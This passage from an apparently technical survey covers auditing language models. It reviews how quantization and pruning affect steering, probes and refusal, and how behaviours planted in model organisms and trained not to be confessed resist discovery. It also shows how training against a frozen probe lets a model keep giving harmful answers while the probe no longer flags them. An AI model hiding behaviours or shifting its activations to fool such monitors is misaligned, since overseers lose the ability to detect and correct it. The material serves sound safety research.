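Makarov compared three clustered maps. The first used 4 clusters and the default settings from the code of CHaRS, a published method. The second, a "selective" map, used 32 clusters and gave most of the weight to those nearest the token. The third also used 32 clusters but mixed them so evenly that every token received nearly the same push. Unlike the other two, the third map did not account for how many activations each cluster contained.

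The models continued 3,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, and a classifier scored their continuations from 0 to 1. Without steering, the average toxicity was 0.167 for Gemma and 0.213 for Granite. Adding three times the single vector reduced these averages to 0.025 and 0.050. The table compares the toxicity that remained with each clustered map to the toxicity that remained with a single vector fitted on the same kind of activations, both at this strength.

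| Map, at full precision | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|
| CHaRS defaults | +2% | +1% |
| Selective | −39% | −61% |
| Nearly uniform | −30% | −29% |

The selective map kept its advantage after quantization. Under both INT8 and NF4, it removed 88% to 92% of the toxicity that the same quantized model produced without steering. It left 29% to 46% less toxicity than the single vector on Gemma, and 56% to 60% less on Granite. Its advantage also held under two other classifiers on Granite at full precision, but clearly under only one of them on Gemma. NF4 made the unsteered models more toxic, by 12% for Granite and 8% for Gemma, although the Gemma increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

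Makarov also applied maps fitted at full precision to the NF4 models and compared them with maps refitted on those models. Toxicity did not differ significantly for the single vector, the CHaRS defaults or the selective map. For the nearly uniform map, the refitted version left more toxicity in four of six comparisons. Refitting may not be the cause, because such maps were unstable even at full precision, where changing only the random seed for the clustering shifted their average push by 12% to 29%.

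"No significant difference" means only that the data are compatible with zero difference. Suppose a reused map leaves 5% more toxicity, with a 95% confidence interval from −4% to +14%. That interval includes zero, but it also includes a 14% increase. To show that two methods are equivalent, a researcher has to set an acceptable margin of difference in advance and show that the whole interval falls within it.

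Bhandari and Wade measured how much accuracy on school mathematics problems a model lost when they steered its sentiment, adjusting the steering strength to get a comparable effect at each precision. Compared with full precision, the loss differed by −1.0 percentage point under INT8 (90% interval −2.6 to +0.7) and by −1.7 points under NF4 (−6.7 to +3.3). Both intervals contain zero, but only the INT8 interval was narrow enough for them to call the loss equivalent to that at full precision.

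Makarov reports no equivalence test for the reused maps, but the confidence intervals limit the possible harm. Apart from the unstable map, reuse added at most 14% of the toxicity that remains after steering with the single vector. On Granite at the highest strength, this is an increase of about 0.007, compared with a toxicity of 0.213 without steering. An auditor who can accept an increase of that size has reasonable grounds to reuse the map on these two models.

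### Saliency maps and self-explanations

Quantizing a model can change its saliency maps much more than its accuracy. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) quantized the weights of five image classifiers that distinguish pizza from steak or bikes from bicycles. They made maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, and with LIME, which alters parts of the image many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. The table gives the average correlation between the maps before and after quantization.

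| Classifier | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The choice of classifier mattered more than the number of bits. EfficientNet-B0's maps changed more at 8 bits than DenseNet161's did at 4.

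A map that changes after quantization may still be accurate, because the quantized model may use different pixels. Rabbi and colleagues tested the maps' accuracy by removing the highest-scoring regions from an image and, separately, adding them back to a blurred copy. They scored each map by the gap between the model's average confidence in the two tests, with a larger gap meaning a more faithful map. For EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps, the gap fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 at 4 bits, although the maps had almost nothing in common with the originals. The gap for VGG19's LIME maps fell more, from 0.43 to 0.34. MobileNetV2's LIME maps were poor explanations even before quantization, with a gap of only 0.06, so their low correlation with the maps made after quantization is weak evidence that the model's reasoning changed.

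For language models, the evidence is more about neurons than input words. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, used integrated gradients to count salient neurons, defined as those scoring above 80% of the top neuron's score, in three layers of five models. From 16 bits to 4 bits, the count rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 and fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. These counts don't show whether the same neurons remained important. A drop in the top neuron's score alone could also raise the count by lowering the threshold.

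Other measurements changed less. The share of neurons that stay near zero on every input was almost the same at each precision. How well the models' confidence matched their accuracy changed slightly, improving in some cases and worsening in others. However, 4-bit quantization reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy at recognising toxic comments by 14 percentage points, so an effect that is small on average can be large on a particular task.

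Quantization can also affect how well a model explains its own answers. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) studied two kinds of self-explanation, in which the model either gives its reasons or edits the input just enough to change its answer. Across six models with 7 to 72 billion weights, three kinds of quantization typically reduced the quality of these explanations by up to 4.4% and their faithfulness by up to 3.9%. Larger models kept more of their faithfulness, but no quantization method was best throughout, and some quantized models did better than the originals.

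In a study with 48 people, quantization lowered ratings of the coherence and trustworthiness of self-explanations by up to 8.5%. A language model that rated the same explanations did not reproduce the human ratings, so an auditor who relies on self-explanations should have people check a sample from the quantized model.

### A tool can still work on a less safe model

Quantization can change how safely a model behaves, which is a separate question from whether a tool still reads the model correctly. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 quantized versions of six models. In ten versions, refusal of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points, although a standard measure of text quality fell by at most about two points. The worst was a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights. Seven of the ten used GPTQ or AWQ. In versions with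 5 to 8 bits, refusal as judged by another model changed by less than three points.

The refusal direction kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every GPTQ and AWQ version, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so it doesn't show how far harmful prompts now lie along the refusal direction or how later layers respond to them. An auditor who saw only this score could reasonably expect a refusal probe to keep working, but would have no evidence that the model still refuses.

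Quantization can also affect some kinds of unsafe behaviour more than others. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compared versions of Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts from each of several benchmarks and used another model to judge the answers.

| Measure | 16 bits | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with deceptive requests | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Complied with harmful requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
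| Followed ordinary instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |

The clearest change is the 11-point rise in deception at INT4. If we treat the two versions' answers as independent samples, the 95% interval for that rise is roughly 3 to 19 points. The smaller changes in compliance with deceptive or harmful requests could be chance. The benchmark measures whether a model goes along with deceptive requests, so the result doesn't show that quantization makes a model deceive people unprompted. The result also comes from a single small model.

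Two 4-bit methods can change the same behaviour in opposite directions. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, used number sequences to give Qwen2.5-7B a hidden preference for pandas, as in the cat experiment described earlier. They measured how likely the model was to name the panda as its favourite animal. The ranges cover two training runs.

| Precision | Models with the preference | Control models |
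|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 53–56% | 17% |
| 4 bits, HQQ | 61–67% | 17% |
| 4 bits, NF4 | 28–30% | 18% |

HQQ, another 4-bit rounding method, produced errors within 4% of the size of NF4's, but they were arranged differently. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors within each group of 64 weights, the gap between the panda models and the controls ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its 16-bit value. As in the small example above, the same errors can cancel or add up depending on which inputs they are multiplied by.

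The internal trace of the preference changed much less. Both methods preserved over 99% of the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights, and under HQQ the matching direction in the activations kept up to 98% of its strength. An auditor could have found the trace at either precision but could not have used it to predict how often the deployed model would say "panda". Models fine-tuned on text that openly praised pandas hardly changed under either method. A developer can't know which case applies to an undiscovered behaviour, so the final behavioural tests should use the same quantized weights that users will get.

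### Pruning

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero, so the errors are all in those weights. In the earlier example, setting the two smallest weights to zero creates errors of −0.04 and −0.18 and leaves the other three weights exact.

Pruning, which removes weights, can disturb directions more than quantization does. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared 4-bit quantization with pruning half the weights in the image-processing parts of two models. They matched features between the original and compressed versions. The matched features had average cosine similarities of 0.69 and 0.73 after quantization, compared with 0.10 and 0.47 after pruning. But pruning left more features with a match and changed the ranking of minor components much less. A saved direction may therefore survive quantization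 better than pruning, but the reverse may be true of a saved list of a circuit's minor components.

Refusal shows a similar contrast between pruning and quantization. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) found that the source position of the refusal direction moved in most of the pruned models but in none of the quantized ones. Lighter pruning may be more like quantization. When Duan removed about 16% of Gemma-2-2B's weights, the SAE features that failed were largely the same ones that failed under 6-bit quantization.

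Heavier pruning can disable a circuit or make it work against the right answer. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2 Small and tested the circuit of 26 attention heads that picks the right name in the task about John and Mary. The original model was right 94.8% of the time. When they removed half of the attention heads, chosen by the size of their weights, they eliminated the heads that write the answer, and accuracy fell to 45.7%, near chance.

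Removing 30% of the MLP neurons, again chosen by weight size, left all 26 heads in place but reduced accuracy to 17.7%, far below chance. The heads that copy a name to the output still worked, but they copied the wrong one. One of them gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that pruning removed the largest neurons, which the heads rely on to find the right name. But they describe their method as removing the smallest neurons, so this explanation is doubtful, although the reversal is clear.

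The pruned model's outputs on this task were plainly abnormal, so testing it on the task would have caught the problem. General checks were less informative. Perplexity rose from 11.5 to 74.6, a sign of serious damage, but a model with 30% of its heads removed at random had a perplexity of 140.1 and still chose the right name twice as often as the pruned model. Checking that the circuit's heads were still present would have been more misleading, since all of them were. To detect the reversal from the model's internals, an auditor would have to measure what each head contributes to the answer after pruning.

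## Does the way a behaviour was trained in decide whether auditors can find it?

The training method can largely determine whether an auditor finds a hidden behaviour, even among models that show the behaviour equally often. When researchers trained the same habit into a model in several ways, a tool that exposed it in one version barely detected it in another. Auditing is harder than reusing a probe because the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

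### Why researchers plant behaviours

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's unwanted behaviours, so when a tool finds nothing, there may be nothing to find or the tool may have missed something. Researchers therefore train a known behaviour into a model, called a model organism, and test whether an auditor who hasn't been told about the behaviour can find it.

They usually do this by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished chat model further on a small dataset about the behaviour. The data can be demonstrations of the assistant behaving as intended, or invented documents that describe the behaviour. For example, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, wrote 40,000 documents about fictional tests of an AI called PRISM-4. A model trained on the documents behaved as they described when told it was PRISM-4.

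Narrow fine-tuning takes little compute, but most of a deployed model's behaviours come from much broader training. A tool could do well on narrowly fine-tuned model organisms by detecting the unusual training instead of the behaviour.

### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this concern is justified. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after narrow fine-tuning, and averaged the change in its activations at each of the first five tokens:

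average change = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*_after(*xᵢ*) − *h*_before(*xᵢ*))

Averaging the changes that fine-tuning causes across many texts keeps the part they share and cancels most of the rest. Suppose the change on each text is a constant part of length 1 plus a random part of typical length 10. Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the random part a hundredfold, to about 0.1, while the constant part stays at 1.

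They read the average in two ways. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and records which words the model predicts. Steering uses it as a steering vector. For a model that had picked up a preference for cats from number sequences, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among its top words, and steering turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into text about a "cozy cat coffee".

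The tests covered 33 model organisms built on models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An AI agent that had these readings and could send five prompts to the models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the readings did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by favouring cakes whatever the input. When Minder and colleagues removed the average change from the fine-tuned models' activations, the loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested. In two of them, the loss on ordinary text fell, so the average change had been making those models worse outside the fine-tuning data.

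Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. One unrelated document for every ten about the behaviour made a clear difference, and when the amounts were equal, the agent could no longer reliably identify anything beyond the subject. But models trained on the mixed data also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so the traces may have weakened partly because the behaviour was weaker. Broad chat training left few or no detectable traces.

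### The same behaviours, trained in four ways

AuditBench shows how much the choice of training matters in a larger model. Sheshadri and colleagues used either demonstrations or documents to plant 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a hidden preference for Russia's interests, in Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained each model not to confess, using either SFT or KTO, a form of preference training that also penalises confessions. This gave 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each one, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour.

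Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of its attempts on models trained on documents and then with SFT, but only 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO. Tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on both KTO groups. A tool can lower success by distracting the investigator from questions that would have worked.

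These differences don't all come from how readable the models' activations were. Document-trained models also confessed more readily. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't equalise how strongly the models showed each behaviour, and a stronger behaviour is easier to notice by any method.

### Models matched on behaviour

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, addressed the difference in strength directly. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B:

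- CakeBake models believe eight false facts about baking, such as that cakes need a 450°F oven and frozen butter.
- ItalianFood models favour Italian dishes when someone asks about food.
- MilitarySubmarine models bring up submarines in discussions of military matters.

The researchers used seven training methods for each behaviour and base model. Six fine-tuned a finished model on demonstrations, documents or preference pairs (DPO), each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, repeated the preference stage of OLMo's original training with under 2.5% of about 378,000 pairs changed or added to train in the behaviour. This method is closer to how a real model might acquire a behaviour by accident, although for Gemma the researchers had to add the stage to a finished model. Repeats with different data orders and another source of data brought the total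 to 61 models.

The researchers then adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until all versions showed a given behaviour about equally often on relevant prompts. On held-out prompts, the rates were about 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines, and nearly all versions were within six percentage points of the integrated version. The behaviours appeared in at most 1% of answers to unrelated prompts. They left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results because an AI investigator could often guess the models' behaviour from ordinary answers.

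### The four tools

The researchers mainly gave each tool the difference between a model's activations and those of an earlier checkpoint. For the oracles and steering, they used prompts unrelated to the behaviour.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), an oracle revealed a secret word that a model gave clues to but didn't say. In the Lottery tests, an AI investigator that didn't know the behaviour tried to guess it from the oracle's descriptions. "Oracle accuracy" is the share of judgements in which the guess was counted as correct.

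*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text alone. This weakness is less of a problem here, because a prompt about rainy-day activities contains no clue about submarines.

The logit lens applies the model's last step, which normally turns the final activation into scores for each possible next word, to an activation from an earlier layer:

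word scores = *U* · norm(*h*)

Here *U* is the model's output matrix and norm is its final rescaling step. The tool's score is the total probability of those among the top 100 words that relate to the behaviour. The Jacobian lens adds a correction for how representations change between layers, which makes early layers easier to read. The last layer needs no correction, so the two lenses give the same result there.

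The fourth tool was steering with the average activation difference, much as Minder and colleagues had done. An AI investigator compared steered and unsteered answers and guessed the behaviour, and a judge rated the guess from 1 to 5.

### Equal behaviour, unequal readings

Readings varied widely even when the models' behaviour was nearly the same. The table shows the last-layer logit lens results for the submarine models based on OLMo.

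| Training method | Answers mentioning submarines | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO afterwards, mixed data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO afterwards, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The integrated model mentioned submarines most often, yet its reading was a twentieth of the highest. Integrated DPO was also the hardest or second hardest to read with oracles and steering in nearly every comparison, on both base models. The main exception was the logit lens on ItalianFood, where the integrated model scored highest, but with only 2.4% and at a layer where the readings for this behaviour did not exceed the noise.

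Apart from this, no ranking of training methods held generally. The order changed between behaviours, between tools and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. The source of the training data also mattered. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the submarine models on newly generated examples, the models became harder to read, even though they showed the behaviour at a similar rate. Chance differences in training don't seem to explain this variation, because training the cake models on the data in three different orders gave similar results. The researchers didn't repeat that test on the other two behaviours, which were easier to read.

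Mixing unrelated data into the training set had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found a reliable reduction, but they kept the amount of behaviour data fixed, so mixing also tended to weaken the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues trained their mixed models until they showed the behaviour as often as the unmixed ones. For the OLMo cake models trained with DPO, this took about 6,750 examples of the behaviour, compared with 2,700 for the unmixed models. The extra training may have restored the traces that mixing would otherwise have removed.

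The amount of training may also explain why the cake facts were much harder to find here than in the 2025 study. Minder and colleagues trained on 40,000 documents about the false facts, while the document-trained cake models in the Lottery used fewer than 1,000. Minder and colleagues also found that training on fewer documents weakened the traces.

Damage to a model's general abilities could be another factor. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retested 19 models made with the Lottery's methods. Some had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation but showed the planted behaviour as often as models that hadn't. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their abilities, with a correlation of 0.76 between its readings and scores on a general-knowledge test. So heavy-handed training doesn't always make a behaviour easier to read. But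 with 19 models and only three behaviours, the correlation can't show whether the damage itself hides the behaviour.

This leaves researchers with conflicting advice on how to make realistic organisms. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Wang and colleagues warn against mixing in chat data arbitrarily, and suggest averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

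new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × fine-tuned weights

A lower *q* keeps the model closer to the original but also weakens the planted behaviour, so the researcher has to find a compromise.

### Reliance on an earlier checkpoint

The readings in the table depend on comparing each model with its earlier checkpoint. When Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the submarine models alone, related words received less than 0.1% of the probability at every layer tested. An outside auditor may not have access to the developer's earlier checkpoints.

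The earlier checkpoint may not need to be close to the final model. Minder and colleagues compared ten narrowly fine-tuned chat models with their base models, so the difference also included all the chat training. The agent still identified the planted facts about as well as it did with a closer checkpoint. However, these models were trained heavily on documents, and subtler behaviours could be harder to separate from the rest of post-training.

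### Distillation

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 student models on answers written by the planted models or by models only prompted to show the behaviour. Gemma students learned from OLMo teachers and vice versa, which avoids the hidden transfer of traits that can occur between copies of the same model. The researchers again matched the students on how often they showed the behaviour.

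Oracle accuracy averaged 41.1% on the directly trained models and 16.3% on their students. The teacher's own training made a large difference.

| How the teacher was trained | Oracle accuracy on students |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Documents | 21.7% |
| DPO, all kinds | 5.6% |

Guesses about the behaviour of students of ordinary DPO teachers succeeded even less often than guesses about models trained with integrated DPO, at 6.0% compared with 10.8%. The 6.0% figure is close to noise. When judges checked guesses against the wrong behaviour, the researchers estimated a false success rate of up to about 6%, depending on the behaviour and layer. The students also took much less computing time to make. Fine-tuning one takes about half an hour on a single processor, while an integrated run takes about four hours on four.

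Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct fine-tuning leaves traces of its unnatural style, and that a student lacks them because it learns from the teacher's ordinary answers. Dilution could also contribute. Only about 12% of an ItalianFood teacher's answers show the preference, so most of the student's training examples don't contain it. But dilution can't explain why DPO teachers produced less readable students than demonstration teachers, because both kinds of teacher showed the behaviour about equally often.

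Distillation doesn't always hide a behaviour, since students of the prompted teachers were among the easiest to read. But those teachers and some of their students sometimes showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts, which gave the tools more to detect. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how readable the students would have been if the behaviour had appeared only in its intended context.

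These results come from models with about a billion weights and from behaviours that no one would need to hide. A larger model might represent deception or sabotage differently from a fondness for submarines. The researchers changed only the preference stage of training, so the results don't show what happens when a model acquires a habit in pretraining or reinforcement learning. They expect habits acquired earlier to be harder to find, but haven't tested this.

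### Behaviours that nobody planted

Researchers can also avoid the peculiarities of narrow fine-tuning by studying behaviours that models already have. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviours in a model's answers to mostly real user prompts. An AI agent then edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

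In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the two parameters to *a* and *b*, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had caused it.

The researchers used such experiments to test interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a description of one proposed edit, then estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. Edits counted as true cases if they had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false cases if they had changed it by at most 15. Some predictors could also consult a tool up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, an SAE and a natural-language autoencoder,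 which is trained to describe a single activation in free text.

None of the tools helped. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 cases from Gemma 3 27B.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

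The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and with more tool calls allowed. The tools changed Opus's answer in 8% to 16% of cases, so the predictors weren't simply ignoring them. The language autoencoder mostly pushed Opus towards predicting no effect. This raised Opus's accuracy from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but lowered it from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because they produce something out of place. If "submarine" is active while a model writes about gardening, an auditor has a clue that isn't in the text. In the randomNum case, the cause was already visible in the prompt, and the predictor needed to know whether it affected the behaviour. The tools almost never revealed this. When the edit did change the behaviour, the language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause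 in only 0.6% of cases.

CHIVE doesn't isolate the effect of training, because both the task and the origin of the behaviour differ from those in earlier audits. Earlier auditors had to discover an unknown habit, while CHIVE's predictors already knew the behaviour and had to judge a possible cause. Giving predictors the same task on planted behaviours would show whether the task or the behaviour's origin explains the difference in results. The earlier successes were also uneven, since SAEs gave little overall benefit in AuditBench.

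The test also excludes steering and activation patching, because a predictor that could change the model's activations would nearly be running the experiment it was supposed to predict. It doesn't cover cases where no simple edit can reveal the cause, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately recognised a test. In an Anthropic blog post about the work, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note that the company often uses these tools for such cases. They still consider the tools useful for detecting internal states, but consider causal claims based on them only suggestive.

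### Why a probe can survive when discovery fails

Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests kept nearly all their accuracy on distilled student models. In the Lottery, oracles were less than half as accurate on students as on directly trained models. These results are compatible because the tasks require different information. Someone building a probe has labelled examples of a general concept, and Tsatsos's students had also started from the probed model's weights. The Lottery's investigators had no labels and didn't know which concept to look for.

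A simplified model shows how a behaviour can be easy to read with labels and hard to discover without them. Suppose training changes a model's activation on prompt *x* by

change(*x*) = *c* + *t*(*x*) · *v*

The vector *c* is a constant trace on every prompt, and *v* is a change that appears only on relevant prompts, where *t*(*x*) is 1 instead of 0. An auditor who uses unrelated text therefore sees only *c*. If another training method produces the same *v* but a *c* one tenth as long, the model can behave the same way on relevant prompts while leaving a much weaker trace on unrelated ones. The smaller *c* does not affect a probe fitted on labelled prompts of both kinds, because *c* is the same for both and cancels out in the comparison between them.

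Some of Szablewski and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. They applied SAEs to 12 of the Gemma models and counted features related to the planted behaviour. With general prompts, only one model scored above the noise. With military prompts that didn't mention submarines, all five submarine models did. Food prompts helped much less with the seven Italian food models. Only one of them scored above the noise, and on only one of two measures.

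Nobody has yet fitted labelled probes to the distilled Lottery students, which would test the explanation directly. An auditor who suspects that a behaviour involves a particular subject should run prompts about that subject, since a behaviour that is almost undetectable on unrelated text may still be detectable on these prompts.

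## Can a probe be trusted once the model has been trained against it?

A probe that developers use as a training signal can stop flagging a behaviour that the model still shows. New probes fitted after such training have usually worked, but few experiments have checked this, and most of them tested for properties that also show in the model's answers.

Training against a probe rewards the model for a low probe score. Ordinary fine-tuning also shifts the probe's scores, but as a side effect. Developers might want to train against a probe because the model's activations could reveal something its answer doesn't, such as whether the model believes what it is saying.

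### What the loss allows

The loss in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* has two parts. Let *z* be the probe's score for one token of the model's answer, where a positive score means harmful:

loss = average of max(0, 1 + *z*) + β × KL

The first term is the probe penalty, which is zero once every token scores −1 or lower. The second term, weighted by β, is the KL divergence between the original and new models' predictions on ordinary harmless conversations. It helps the model keep its abilities but doesn't directly restrict how the model answers harmful requests.

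A model can reduce this loss by no longer giving harmful answers, as the developer intends, or by shifting its activations while still giving them. Suppose harmful answers score 1 and harmless ones score −1. If training lowers every score by 2, harmful answers score −1 and harmless ones −3, and the penalty disappears. The probe still ranks every harmful answer above every harmless one, but with its threshold at 0 it no longer flags anything. The model could also answer harmful requests with gibberish, since the KL term covers only harmless conversations.

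Refitting the probe during training removes the advantage of a uniform shift. In the example, the new boundary would lie halfway between −3 and −1, so the probe would flag harmful answers again. The model would then have to change its answers or make the two kinds of activation harder to tell apart. The second option would hinder later audits.

### Reducing toxicity in a small model

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained Gemma-3-1B, a small base model, using linear probes for toxicity. They fitted each probe on 500 of the model's responses to toxic online comments, using a separate text classifier to label the responses.

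In the supervised method, the model learned to predict toxic comments while the loss penalised the toxicity that a frozen probe read from its activations:

loss = prediction loss + λ × probe's estimated probability of toxicity

In the preference method, the model wrote five responses to each comment. The responses that the probe scored as least and most toxic became the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. The probe is used only to select training examples in this method, while in the supervised method the gradient passes through the probe and directly changes the activations it reads.

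Wehner and Fritz then measured the AUC of the probes used in training, held-out probes, and new probes fitted after training.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
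| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of responses were toxic. Supervised training on toxic comments raised this share, and the penalty prevented little of the increase. The difference between 38% and 35% is three responses out of 100. After training with the penalty, the probes used in that training ranked responses slightly less well, but new probes did as well as before. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the penalty mostly lowered all the probe scores together, so resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

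The DPO result is more surprising, because toxicity was easier to detect when a probe had chosen the training pairs than when the text classifier had. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning preferences based on a probe's scores encourages the model to preserve the distinction the probe relies on. But they ran each condition only once, and after DPO there were few toxic responses for fitting new probes (about 55 in a sample of 500, at a rate of 11%). The new probes also scored lower than the held-out probes (0.770 versus 0.866) even though they were fitted on the current model, which suggests that they had too few examples.

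### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

The experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* put more pressure on the probe. The researchers began with two models that comply with harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, whose developer hadn't trained it to refuse, and the other was a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal behaviour removed. For up to 50 steps, each model answered a few harmful and harmless prompts, and the researchers updated a LoRA using the loss above. They compared three ways of treating the probe:

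- A frozen probe stays the same throughout.
- A continuously updated probe trains further from its current weights after each change to the model.
- A retrained probe starts from scratch after each change.

Each refit used the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless texts, run through the current model. Besides a single linear probe, the researchers tried a group of 16 nonlinear probes that flags a token if any member does. Another model then rated answers to 40 new harmful prompts on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

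| Probe treatment | Mistral, one probe | Mistral, group | Llama, one probe | Llama, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Retrained | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Refitting the probes made most of the difference, and the type of probe mattered less. With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero while the models continued to give harmful answers, because the scores of harmful and harmless answers had moved down together, as in the example above. The differences between updated and retrained probes are too small to interpret. The Llama model trained against one updated probe scored 0.22 in one evaluation and 0.35 in another on the same prompts.

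With continuously updated probes, the models scored low on harmfulness, but at most 1% of their answers were explicit refusals. When asked for a bomb tutorial, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish". Other answers only appeared to comply, and many, especially from Mistral, were repetitive or broken text. The loss did not rule out these kinds of answers.

To make a model more honest, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against continuously updated probes for dishonest answers. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of linear probes, and the answers stayed coherent. When asked to argue that the T. rex never existed, the model trained against a group of nonlinear probes cited the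 evidence that it did. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best of up to 30 checkpoints using the same benchmark. They also didn't report results for a frozen probe, so the evidence for refitting comes from the harmfulness results.

The comparison with other methods covered only harmfulness. On Mistral, training against updated probes gave a better balance of safety and general ability than DPO when both used 500 to 1,000 pairs of answers. With 5,000 pairs, the two were about equal. Steering did worse at every data size. On Llama, DPO resisted one attack best but gave little protection when the attacker supplied the beginning of the answer.

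The safety gained from probe training was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness score of the Llama model trained against the updated group from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning barely changed the score of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which went from 0.11 to 0.12.

### Whether new probes still work

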